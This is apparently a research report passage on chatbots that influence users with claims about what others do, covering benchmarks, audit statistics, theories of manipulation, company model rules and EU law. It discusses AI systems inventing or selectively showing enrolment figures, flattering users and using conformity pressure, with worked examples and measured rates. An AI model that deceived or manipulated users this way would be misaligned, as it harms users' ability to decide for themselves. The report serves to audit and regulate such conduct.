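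Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, put together 660 prompts to test chatbots for dark patterns, meaning designs that manipulate users against their own intentions. The prompts cover six categories:

- favouring the developer's own brand
- encouraging users to treat the chatbot as a friend
- sycophancy
- posing as human
- producing harmful content
- changing the meaning of a text while rewording it

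Kran and colleagues compared their categories with an established list of dark patterns that includes "fake social proof". They consider this pattern partly covered by their sycophancy category, because a chatbot that reinforces a user's echo chamber can misrepresent what most people believe. They add that chatbots do not generate direct fake reviews or testimonials. However, a chatbot can still create fake social proof by making up an enrolment figure.

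In one of DarkBench's sycophancy prompts, the user says that many people believe the Earth is flat and invites the chatbot to agree. This tests whether the chatbot gives in to a norm message, not whether it produces one. A chatbot could therefore do well on DarkBench while regularly telling users that most people like them have signed up.

Researchers can use classifiers to look for norm messages if they give them a suitable label. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) used a small language model to label messages between AI agents according to six principles of persuasion, including social proof. Human evaluators who did not know where the labels came from judged 87.3 per cent of them correct. This is encouraging, but the figure is an average over all six principles, so accuracy for social proof alone could be higher or lower.

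*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) reports much worse results for a classifier that has to distinguish 23 persuasion techniques in nine languages. The classifier's average F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.24 when every technique counted equally and 0.42 when common techniques counted for more.

### Checking the facts

Fact-checking tests only whether a statement is true, so it doesn't require deciding what counts as pressure. It works well when a message names a group and gives a percentage. The table shows fact-checking applied to the five replies about the share plan.

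| Reply | What a fact-checker can do | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A 15 per cent discount | Read the plan's rules | The risk that the share price will fall |
| 68 of 100, from the records | Compare it with the records | Whether colleagues decided independently |
| 68 of 100, made up | Compare it with the records | The invention, if the figure happens to be right |
| "Most people at your stage have signed up; when would you like to start?" | Nothing until someone defines "your stage" | The assumption that she will join |
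| "Many people feel nervous at first and are glad later" | Very little, since "many" has no minimum | The people who regretted joining |

A chatbot that makes up a figure about what other people think or do can be right by luck, but it will probably be wrong next time. A fact-checker can't tell that it guessed without knowing whether it consulted the relevant records before replying.

To check a claimed percentage, a fact-checker needs records or a survey of the group it describes, and these may not exist for a group as specific as "new parents in your pay grade". Asking another language model is not enough, because models tend to make the same mistakes about what groups think.

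When a chatbot only hints at how common a behaviour is, a tester can check what readers conclude. Suppose that 53 per cent of people at the employee's stage have joined the plan and the chatbot writes, "People at your stage join the plan." If test readers estimate on average that 85 per cent have joined, the sentence has misled them by 32 percentage points, even though it contains no figure. This method requires knowing the true figure, and it works less well when readers disagree about who is at the employee's stage.

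### Auditing many conversations

Some kinds of influence cannot be seen in a single conversation. For example, a chatbot might mention what most people think only when this favours one side of an issue, even though each statement is true. An auditor could look for this by comparing conversations about the case for a policy with conversations about the case against it.

Suppose the chatbot claims majority support in 12 per cent of conversations on one side and 10 per cent on the other. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 per cent significance level, the auditor needs

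n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

conversations per side. With p₁ = 0.12 and p₂ = 0.10, this is 7.84 × (0.1056 + 0.0900) / 0.0004, or about 3,800. A difference between 20 and 10 per cent would take only about 200 per side. A journalist with a few hundred test conversations could therefore find a crude bias but not a subtle one. The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent, so 3,800 conversations with the same 50 users would provide less evidence.

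A difference would not prove that the chatbot was biased. If 70 per cent of the public supports the policy, a chatbot that reports opinion accurately may mention majority support more often on that side. The auditor should compare the claims with polls, or choose issues on which the public is evenly divided.

Nobody can read thousands of conversations quickly, so the auditor will probably use a classifier. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of norm messages (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95 per cent of other messages (its specificity). If 1 per cent of 10,000 messages are norm messages, it flags 90 of those 100. It also flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900, which adds 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 flagged messages, about 15 per cent, are therefore norm messages.

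The same classifier looks far better on a test set with many positive examples:

| Share of messages that are targets | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 70% | 98% |

About 70 per cent of the dialogues in MentalManip are manipulative because Wang and colleagues selected for manipulation. During selection, they examined 1,378 film dialogues that GPT-4 had flagged and found that only 464, about a third, were manipulative. In a separate test, GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged 312 of 899 dialogues that annotators had agreed were not manipulative. Current models should do better, but when the target is rare, even a small rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

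It is uncertain how rare norm messages are in ordinary use. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations, found that models often persuade without being asked, mostly by giving information. Logical appeals appeared in 77.4 per cent of conversations in one of its conditions and were more common than social techniques.

Such a classifier can save work, since a person can read 585 flagged messages more easily than 10,000, but an alarm alone is not enough to accuse a chatbot. The auditor can also correct the total for false alarms. If the classifier flags 5.85 per cent of messages, subtracting the expected 5 per cent of false alarms and dividing by 0.85 gives the true rate of 1 per cent. This only works if the auditor knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If that rate is really 5.85 per cent, all the alarms could be false.

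Classification errors also make it harder to compare the two sides. With this classifier, true rates of 12 and 10 per cent are measured as 15.2 and 13.5 per cent. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.7, and the auditor needs about 6,700 conversations per side to detect it instead of 3,800. If the classifier raises false alarms in 7 per cent of conversations on one side and 5 per cent on the other, that difference alone creates a measured gap of about 1.8 points when the true rate is 10 per cent on both. More conversations would make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer, so someone has to check a sample from each side by hand.

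### What an auditor needs to see

An outsider can send test questions to a chatbot and count its norm messages, but cannot see the operator's instructions. Kran and colleagues note that they could not systematically test the private instructions in commercial chatbots. In the eight-week experiment on universal basic income, the hidden instruction barely changed users' views, but anyone with access to the chatbot's instructions could have found it in minutes.

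Besides reading the instructions, the auditor needs a random sample of real conversations, because a model can also pick up habits in training that no instruction mentions. These conversations contain a lot of personal information, so the company would have to remove identifying details or let the auditor work on the company's systems. The sample should come with the model version and a record of any searches or files the chatbot used. The auditor needs that record to tell whether the figure of 68 came from the enrolment system or the chatbot made it up.

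Simulated users are a cheaper substitute, but their results can be misleading. When Akbulut and colleagues had another model play the participant, Gemini used manipulative cues in 64.5 per cent of responses with explicit steering and 22.3 per cent without it, both more than double the rates with real people. The researchers think the simulated participants probably behaved differently from real ones.

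Even complete records of what the chatbot wrote cannot show whether its messages changed anyone's mind. Finding that out would take a randomised trial like the one outlined earlier, which the company could run by removing norm messages from half of its conversations.

### Comparing influence with deliberation

An auditor who finds that a chatbot changes people's views still has to decide whether the change is a problem. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing it with how views change in deliberative polls. Organisers of these polls survey a representative group of citizens, give them balanced information, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. People who disagree about a policy may still accept this as a fair way to change minds.

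The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A control group, made up of a quarter of the participants, discussed travel, and the rest discussed the proposals. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone.

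On average, views of the proposals changed in directions similar to those in the deliberative polls. The association was statistically significant for both political questions and questions about AI, and did not appear in the control group. The models did not clearly differ.

The conversations did not reproduce every effect of deliberation. The gap between the average views of Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the deliberative polls, but did not narrow after conversations with the models. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear more than political opponents do, but did not test this.

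DeliberationBench acknowledges that a similar result does not imply a similar process, which is a serious limitation for detecting norm messages. Suppose deliberation makes people more favourable to a carbon tax because they learn how it works. A chatbot could produce the same change by telling users that most people like them already support the tax, and the benchmark would count this in the chatbot's favour. The deliberative polls may also contain some norm-based influence, since participants hear what others in their group think.

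The benchmark is more useful for finding changes that need an explanation. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating each large difference from the deliberative polls, and they are especially concerned about differences that benefit the company behind the model. To look for norm messages, investigators would read the conversations and check what the chatbot told people about what others think or do.

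## When a norm message counts as manipulation, and what AI companies' rules say

An investigator who finds a norm message in a chatbot's conversations still has to decide whether it was manipulative. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, so the same sentence about the share plan is manipulative under some accounts but not others. AI companies prohibit manipulation in several of their rules, usually without specifying which account they mean.

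### Four accounts of manipulation

On one view, manipulation changes what someone thinks or does by getting around their reasoning. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, borrow a distinction from the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby. An influence *bypasses* reason if it works outside a person's awareness, and *counters* reason if it stirs up feelings or desires that the person notices but that conflict with their judgement. Lies are hard to fit into this view. An employee who reads a made-up figure of 68 colleagues may reason well about it and go wrong only because the figure is false.

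The philosopher Robert Noggle's account covers lies more easily. For Noggle, a manipulator tries to induce a "faulty mental state" (quoted in Akbulut et al.). This can be a false belief, a desire that the person has no good reason for, or an emotion that does not fit her situation. The state must be faulty by the influencer's own standards, so a colleague who passes on a wrong figure in good faith has not manipulated anyone.

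Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly steering a person's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes decisions. The influence can be hidden even when the message is in plain sight, for example if the reader doesn't know why she is seeing it.

Michael Klenk objects that manipulation need not be hidden. A parent who uses guilt to get their child to visit may be entirely open about it. He proposes that manipulators are careless, in that they choose a method because it works and don't care whether it shows the other person any good reasons. Applying this test to a chatbot means asking why it gave one reply instead of another.

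The table applies the accounts to the five replies from the opening example, assuming that the employer set up the chatbot to raise enrolment.

| Reply | Gets around reasoning? | Induces a faulty mental state? | Hidden influence? | Indifferent to her reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 15 per cent discount | No | No | No | Probably not |
| 68 of 100, from the records | No | No | Only if the purpose is hidden | Depends on why she sees it |
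| 68 of 100, made up | Not clearly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Most people at your stage have signed up; when would you like to start?" | Partly, since the question skips her decision | Yes, if she takes the matter as settled | Partly | Probably |
| "Many people feel nervous at first and are glad later" | Possibly | Yes, if her worry is justified | Only if the purpose is hidden | Yes, if every worried user gets it |

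The accounts differ most over the last reply. It can be true and well meant, and the employee may know why the chatbot wrote it. But if she is nervous because she cannot afford the contributions, her nervousness is reasonable, and a chatbot that soothes it leaves her less prepared to decide.

The accounts of Noggle and of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum are also difficult to apply to chatbots, because they depend on what the manipulator believes or intends, and it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining an output as manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade that person's decision-making. Klenk's test also works fairly well, because it can apply to the employer. An employer that keeps whichever wording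 produces the most enrolments is selecting for what works, even if nobody decided to deceive the staff.

### A true figure as evidence

The best defence of norm messages is that they can be useful evidence. El-Sayed and colleagues count "relevant facts" and "trustworthy evidence" as means of rational persuasion, and an accurate enrolment figure can be both. An employee can learn a good deal about whether the plan will suit her from other people's decisions, as the example of ten independent colleagues showed. If a chatbot withheld the figure on principle, she would have less evidence to use in her decision.

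Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and co-author of the book *Nudge*, adds that nudges can be open and easy to resist. If a tax letter mentions that nine in ten people pay on time, for example, the figure is in plain view, and anyone who finds it irrelevant can ignore it. But Sunstein regards any influence, including a nudge, as manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage people's capacity for reflection. Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish nudging from manipulation.

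Openness protects people less than this suggests. The Californian households that used less electricity after reading about their neighbours did not feel especially motivated by the sign, although it hung on their front door. Even when a message is easy to ignore, its influence is hard to discount if the reader underestimates it. A chatbot can also respond when a user resists, for instance by citing a different group that she finds harder to dismiss.

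El-Sayed and colleagues are themselves more suspicious of norm messages than their definition requires. They sort the ways in which AI can persuade into six mechanisms and rank each by how likely it is to harm a person's decision-making. Norm messages can fall under at least four of them:

- A made-up figure is deception, which they rank as higher risk.
- Social conformity pressure is one of their "manipulative strategies", also ranked higher. They include statements about what most other people do in a situation.
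- Cherry-picking, which covers leaving out relevant information, belongs to altering the choice environment and ranks as intermediate.
- Fitting the message to the user is personalisation, which ranks lowest.

Taken literally, the taxonomy's entry on conformity would classify an accurate answer to "How many of my colleagues have joined?" as a manipulative strategy. That conflicts with the researchers' own definition, since such an answer exploits no bias and misrepresents nothing. The taxonomy is more useful as a list of things to examine than as a list of offences, and the researchers admit that the ranking is "not an exact science". The definition that Akbulut and colleagues later used to evaluate Gemini no longer mentions statements about what most people do, so it doesn't classify accurate answers like this one as manipulative.

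### A true figure shown only when it helps

A true norm message may still be manipulative if someone chose the figure to steer the user. Suppose a company has many departments of equal size. In half of them, 70 per cent of staff have joined the share plan, and in the other half, 30 per cent have. Employees in every department guess 50 per cent. The company's chatbot looks up the user's department and mentions its figure only if it is above 50 per cent. Otherwise, the chatbot talks about the plan's discount.

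Everything the chatbot writes is true. If employees believe it, those in the high departments now correctly think that 70 per cent of their colleagues have joined. Those in the low departments are told nothing and still think the figure is 50 per cent. The average perceived norm across the company is therefore 60 per cent, while average enrolment is 50 per cent. A chatbot that gave everyone the figure for their own department would have corrected both groups' beliefs.

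A chatbot can also create a misleading impression within a single conversation by choosing which group to quote. Suppose it has enrolment rates for the employee's department, pay grade, age group, office and year of joining. If these five rates vary independently around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of ten points, the highest will average about 62 per cent. A chatbot that always quotes the highest rate will make the plan look more popular among people like her than it is, again without saying anything false.

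The defence that the message provides useful evidence holds for an employee who reads the 70 per cent figure in a department where most people have joined. She has learned something true and relevant, and knowing the chatbot's display rule would not change what she can infer from the figure about her department. The defence fails for her colleague in a department with low participation. If he knew the rule, he could infer from the missing figure that fewer than half of his department had joined, so the practice works on him only because he doesn't know about it.

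The accounts of manipulation divide over his case:

- Nothing has got around his reasoning, because he has received no message about his colleagues to reason about.
- Noggle's test is uncertain, since the chatbot has left a false belief in place without creating it.
- The influence is hidden, although Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would also want to know which weakness it exploits. The likeliest candidate is that people rarely ask what a message has left out.
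- Klenk's test condemns the practice directly. The figure appears when it raises enrolment and disappears when it would help someone hesitate.

This is a good reason to judge the display rule as well as the individual sentence. A simple check is whether the chatbot would have given the figure if it had been 30 per cent.

Advertisements also leave out the customers who stayed away, and few people feel manipulated by that. But readers know that an advertisement is one-sided, whereas an employee may reasonably take her employer's chatbot for an adviser. The omission is much easier to defend if the chatbot says at the start that its job is to promote the plan.

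A norm message can still be manipulative even if joining would be good for the employee. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm done by the process of manipulation, which undermines someone's ability to decide for herself, from any harm done by the outcome. A false norm that led someone to get a useful vaccination would involve only the harm from the process. Noggle treats manipulation as a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. An employer could therefore try to justify selective figures by the money that employees gain, but it would have to explain why telling everyone about the discount was not enough.

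### What the companies' rules cover

The companies' rules apply to different parties. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describe how each company wants its models to behave. Usage policies apply to the people and businesses that use the models, including operators such as the employer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework commit the companies to testing for dangerous capabilities before and after release.

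None of the rules discussed here mentions social proof or conformity, so whether they cover a norm message depends on broader words such as "mislead" and "manipulate". The table gives an interpretation of how far each rule applies to norm messages.

| Rules | Bind | A made-up norm | A true norm shown selectively | A misleading implied norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | The model | Yes, unless the operator overrides the rule | By default, if the omission matters | Probably, by default |
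| OpenAI's usage policies | Operators and users | Yes, as deception | Unclear outside politics | Unclear outside politics |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's constitution | The model | Yes | Yes, if it creates a false impression | Yes |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Operators and users | Yes, in fake reviews and some political uses | Unclear | Unclear |
| Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | Only as part of a severe risk | Only as part of a severe risk | Only as part of a severe risk |

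### OpenAI

Under the rule "Do not lie" in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, the assistant should not, by default, make intentionally untrue statements or deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. This covers the made-up 68, and seems to cover the chatbot that keeps quiet about low enrolment, at least if the employee has asked whether the plan is popular. The rule also applies to well-meant falsehoods. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, and the assistant breaks the rule by assuring him that she will. By the same reasoning, a chatbot should not tell a worried employee that everyone is glad they joined unless it has grounds for thinking so.

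However, an operator can switch the rule off with an explicit instruction. OpenAI gives the example of a business that has built a chatbot called Fred and doesn't want users to know it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, Fred is supposed to reply that it isn't sure. OpenAI says the model should follow such requests "without trying to police the truth", but that a business which misleads people with the output may be breaking the usage policies.

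Operators can also give a chatbot a point of view. In another OpenAI example, the operator tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved answer is a plain no, followed by an argument. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. An employer could presumably tell a chatbot to favour the share plan in the same way.

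An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from February 2025, prohibited the assistant from pursuing an agenda of its own. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced that version, lists "avoiding steering users with an agenda" among its aims. The selective enrolment figure closely fits the version's description of steering, which included concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis, but the principle does not rule it out because the agenda is the employer's.

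Political messages face a stricter rule. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec banned facilitating "the targeted manipulation of political views", according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The ban applied to content aimed at a particular person or group that either exploited their characteristics or contained misinformation. It would cover a false claim, aimed at young women in a district, that most of them support a candidate, but not an accurate national poll shown to everyone.

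OpenAI also sets red lines that rank above all these rules and apply to every use of its models. One is that it will not allow "targeted or scaled" manipulation. The statement does not define manipulation, so it may or may not cover a company-wide chatbot that picks its figures selectively. OpenAI also promises that in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, customisation will not override any rule above the weakest level, which would protect the rule against lying. It encourages, but does not require, businesses that build on its models to do the same. The employee using her company's chatbot therefore has less protection than she would have in ChatGPT.

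OpenAI revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and again in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* do not mention any change to the rules on manipulation, but they say the August revision clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. That could matter when the user is the one who states the norm, for instance by asking how to join the plan "since everyone else has".

OpenAI's usage policies that took effect in October 2025 forbid customers to use its services to manipulate or deceive people, or for political campaigning or lobbying. A campaign that used a chatbot to tell voters what their neighbours think would break the campaigning rule even if every figure were accurate, so OpenAI does not need to decide whether a campaign's norm messages are manipulative.

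The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's system for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. Its first version, in 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk. The April 2025 revision dropped that category, and OpenAI said it would address persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The framework therefore no longer had a separate threshold for a model's ability to persuade people, and OpenAI relied more on rules that operators can partly override.

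### Anthropic

Anthropic's constitution is stricter about true statements that mislead. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which Anthropic says it wants its model Claude to be "non-deceptive" and "non-manipulative". Under the constitution, Claude should not create false impressions through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implicature (suggesting something without stating it). A chatbot following this rule could not quote the highest of five enrolment rates to make the plan look popular. It also could not write "People at your stage join the plan", expecting the employee to think that nearly everyone does.

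The constitution limits Claude to legitimate ways of changing minds, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. An accurate figure that answers the employee's question counts as evidence, but using it would be harder to defend if the chatbot relied on her fear of being the odd one out.

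Operators can adjust much of Claude's behaviour, but they cannot direct it to manipulate users against their interests. The ban on deception applies even when the user would benefit, so an employer could not justify having Claude deceive employees by arguing that a share plan is in their interests.

The employee in a department with low enrolment remains a difficult case. Claude should share relevant information by default, but an operator's legitimate business reasons can outweigh that. If an employer told Claude to discuss only the plan's terms, Claude could probably leave out all enrolment figures. An instruction to mention only high figures looks much more like selective emphasis, although this employee would see the same reply under either instruction.

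Anthropic's usage policy sets more specific rules for its customers, prohibiting fake reviews and artificial political movements that misrepresent their scale. Both create a false descriptive norm. The rule on political movements covers the invented supporters in an online forum even if nobody says how many there are.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A model would reach the manipulation level if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm was reasonably likely to result. A chatbot that misleads a few hundred employees about a share plan would fall far below that level.

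The company's tests measure behaviour and effects that can fall short of its framework's threshold. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, which grew out of the evaluation published with Gemini 3 Pro, count manipulative cues, including social conformity pressure, whether or not anyone is harmed. A high count therefore does not by itself mean that a model has crossed the threshold. The researchers count cues because a developer can reliably observe what a model writes before release, and because frequent cues might predict successful manipulation, although they did not consistently do so in these experiments. The researchers also measure changes in belief and behaviour that fall short of significant harm, partly because small harms to many people could add up to a large harm to society.

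### Whether models follow the rules

A published rule describes how a company wants its model to behave and is not evidence of how the model behaves. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "a target for where we want model behavior to go" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 short conversations to test how well six OpenAI models follow the company's Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the six, graded every reply from 1 to 7, including its own, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Compliance ranged from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, with GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise.

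The test has too few prompts per rule to show how often a model breaks any one rule. It divides the Model Spec into 225 points, and each gets between two and three prompts on average. A model that broke a particular rule in 10 per cent of cases would still pass three independent prompts on it 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). The prompts are also simple and everyday, and Guo and Wolfe report no separate figure for manipulation.

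In *SpecEval* (2025), outside researchers audited 16 models from six companies. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79 per cent of the time on average but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution 84 per cent of the time. These averages don't show which company's models are less manipulative, because the two companies have different rules and have since replaced both models.

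A model can comply perfectly with the Model Spec and still mislead users if an operator explicitly instructs it to. A useful test would therefore vary the operator's instructions as well as the facts. Researchers could give a chatbot real enrolment records for 200 departments, half with enrolment above 50 per cent and half below. They could instruct it to raise enrolment in some conversations, to mention only favourable figures in others, and simply to help in the rest. The difference between how often it mentions the high and low figures would directly measure selective use of norms, without anyone having to judge whether a single sentence was manipulative.

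## What the law covers

A business that tells its chatbot to mislead people may be breaking the law even if the model's own rules allow the instruction. Few laws mention claims about what other people do, so whether such a claim is legal usually depends on who sends the message, what they want from the reader and how much harm results.

Four messages can serve as test cases. The first three come from the share-plan example, in which the employer set up the chatbot to raise enrolment.

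- True statistic: "Of the 100 people in your department, 68 have joined", taken from the enrolment records.
- Invented statistic: the same sentence, made up and wrong.
- Hint: "Most people at your stage have signed up; when would you like to start?"
- Political version: a party's chatbot tells a voter that 68 per cent of people in her town support its candidate, although nobody has run a poll.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

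Article 5(1)(a) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. The ban applies to companies that supply these systems and organisations that use them, so it could cover an employer that uses a chatbot as well as the chatbot's developer. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) sets out how the European Commission interprets the ban. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. To be banned, a practice has to meet every condition at once, and the Commission favours a narrow reading, partly because the fines are high.

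The first condition is that the technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The invented statistic fits the Commission's description of deception, which is presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour. The deception need not be intended, since a system can learn to deceive in training. But the Commission makes an allowance for a chatbot that gets facts wrong incidentally, especially if its provider has warned users and added safeguards. The made-up figure of 68 could therefore be a deceptive technique or an ordinary hallucination. Evidence that the employer rewarded the chatbot for enrolments would suggest a deceptive technique.

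The true statistic is more likely to count as lawful persuasion, which the Commission associates with openness and accurate, relevant information. A chatbot that mentions only high enrolment figures carries more legal risk, because the Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include "misdirection", which means drawing attention to some content so that a person fails to notice other content. The hint might count as purposefully manipulative if it exploits a bias towards conformity, but a court would have to decide how much pressure is enough.

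The technique must also aim to materially distort behaviour, or have that effect. The European Commission takes this to mean a substantial influence, judged by its likely effect on an average member of the targeted group. If a system tailors its messages closely, an authority may instead consider the effect on a particular person. There must be a plausible causal link between the technique and the distortion, based on scientific knowledge and what is known about the system's real-life effects.

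Research on norm messages would therefore be evidence in such a case, and much of it would help the employer. Suppose 60 per cent of employees would join without seeing the invented figure and 62 per cent would join after reading it, a gain typical of messages from public agencies. The figure would then have changed about two decisions in 100. A regulator would have to explain why such a small average change amounts to a substantial influence, though it would not have to identify the two people. Its case would be stronger if the chatbot had picked out employees who were especially likely to follow their colleagues.

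The distortion must also work by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. An employee who has read the plan's rules still knows most of this after reading a false figure, but the figure does much more to impair the decision of an employee who relied on her colleagues because she found the rules confusing.

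Finally, the decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and the European Commission considers how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A discounted share plan may well leave the employee better off. If the invented figure led 200 people to join and each lost £300, they would lose £60,000 in total, but this may still not be a breach, because the Commission also writes that the effect on each individual should be significant.

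The invented statistic is therefore probably not banned, even if it is deceptive, because it doesn't meet the harm condition. A health chatbot that falsely told heart patients that most people stop their medicine once they feel well would be much more likely to fall under the ban, because a patient who did the same could die.

The political version is harder to classify. The ban covers more than buying and selling, and the Commission makes less allowance for hallucinations in sensitive contexts such as elections. But a voter who backs a candidate because of a false poll has not obviously suffered financial or psychological harm. The Commission recognises that harm to society can compound harm to individuals, but this leaves open whether damage to an election would be enough by itself for the ban to apply.

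The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Article 5 in July 2026, adding bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The amendment did not change the wording of Article 5(1)(a), so the 2025 guidelines still describe the current ban on manipulation.

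Article 50 of the AI Act, which took effect in August 2026, also requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. This would help someone who might mistake simulated peers for colleagues. Article 50 does not require the employer to disclose having told the chatbot to raise enrolment.

### Harmful manipulation as a systemic risk

The EU has separate rules for manipulation that powerful models could cause across society. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can show they are doing so by signing the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, as the research centre CSET notes.

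The code defines this risk as enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It lists persuasion, deception and personalised targeting as methods, so a model might pose the risk without stating anything false. It singles out long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. The code covers a broader range of techniques than Article 5(1)(a) but applies at a much larger scale. A share plan in one company would hardly matter, but signatories should examine a model that could invent a convincing local majority for every voter in a country.

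Signatories have to test their models rigorously and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. The code suggests that 20 working days is enough for most such evaluations. It does not require signatories to test norm messages, and they could study persuasion in general without separating claims about other people from arguments. Still, the code partly fills the gap left when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI later signed the code and so committed to assessing harmful manipulation.

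### EU consumer law

For ordinary sales, the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) is a much more promising route because it does not require significant harm. It prohibits misleading practices that are likely to cause the average consumer to make a decision about a product that they would not otherwise have made. Authorities can order a business to stop without proving that anyone lost money or that the business was careless.

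The directive may not protect the employee. It covers businesses promoting products to consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. An employee saving part of her wages looks like a consumer, but an employer offering shares to its staff is not an ordinary seller. The directive would apply much more clearly if a bank's chatbot used the same sentence to sell an investment to the public.

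Even then, the rule on misleading statements does not clearly cover the invented statistic. The rule applies only to false statements about listed subjects, which include a product's main characteristics, its price and any approval of it, but not its popularity. A court might treat colleagues' enrolment as a form of approval, or as information about the product's likely benefits. Otherwise it could apply the directive's general ban on practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to distort consumers' decisions. Making up enrolment figures is hard to reconcile with honest market practice, so the statistic is probably unlawful on one of these grounds.

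Vague claims are hard to check, so the directive also lets an authority require a business to provide evidence for a factual claim, and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient. A bank that used the hint would then have to explain what it meant by "your stage" and show that most people in that group had signed up. The question "when would you like to start?" is harder to challenge this way, because it makes no factual claim beyond what it assumes.

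True statements can also be misleading if their overall presentation deceives people, so this rule could apply to a chatbot that always quotes the highest of five enrolment rates. If the chatbot gives a customer no figure because the rate for his group is low, he has a weaker claim. He would have to show that the missing figure was material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. Sellers do not normally have to report how many people turned a product down.

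The rules on fake reviews are stricter. A 2019 amendment bans false consumer reviews and endorsements, and misrepresenting genuine ones to promote a product, without any need to show that they changed a decision. Its preamble gives social media "likes" as an example of an endorsement. The ban clearly covers an invented satisfied customer and a simulated peer that the seller passes off as a buyer. Whether it covers a bare percentage is less certain, because a percentage reports what people did and attributes no opinion to them. The consumer federation BEUC argues in *How to make online reviews more reliable* (2025) that the EU needs stronger rules on reviews.

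Consumer protection law does not apply when a political party uses conversational AI to sway voters by describing what other people think or do, because voting is not a decision to buy a product and a party seeking votes is not acting as a seller.

### The Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users. A false "most popular" label beside one option would likely count. But the text, reproduced in Prighter's *Online interface design and organisation* (2025), excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers, so a false label used to sell something would usually fall under the consumer directive instead.

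Article 25 also applies only to online platforms, which store what their users post and make it available to the public. An employer's internal chatbot doesn't do this, and neither does a political party's chatbot that talks to each voter privately. A social media site is a platform, but the article concerns how the site designs its interface and does not make every false claim in a user's post unlawful.

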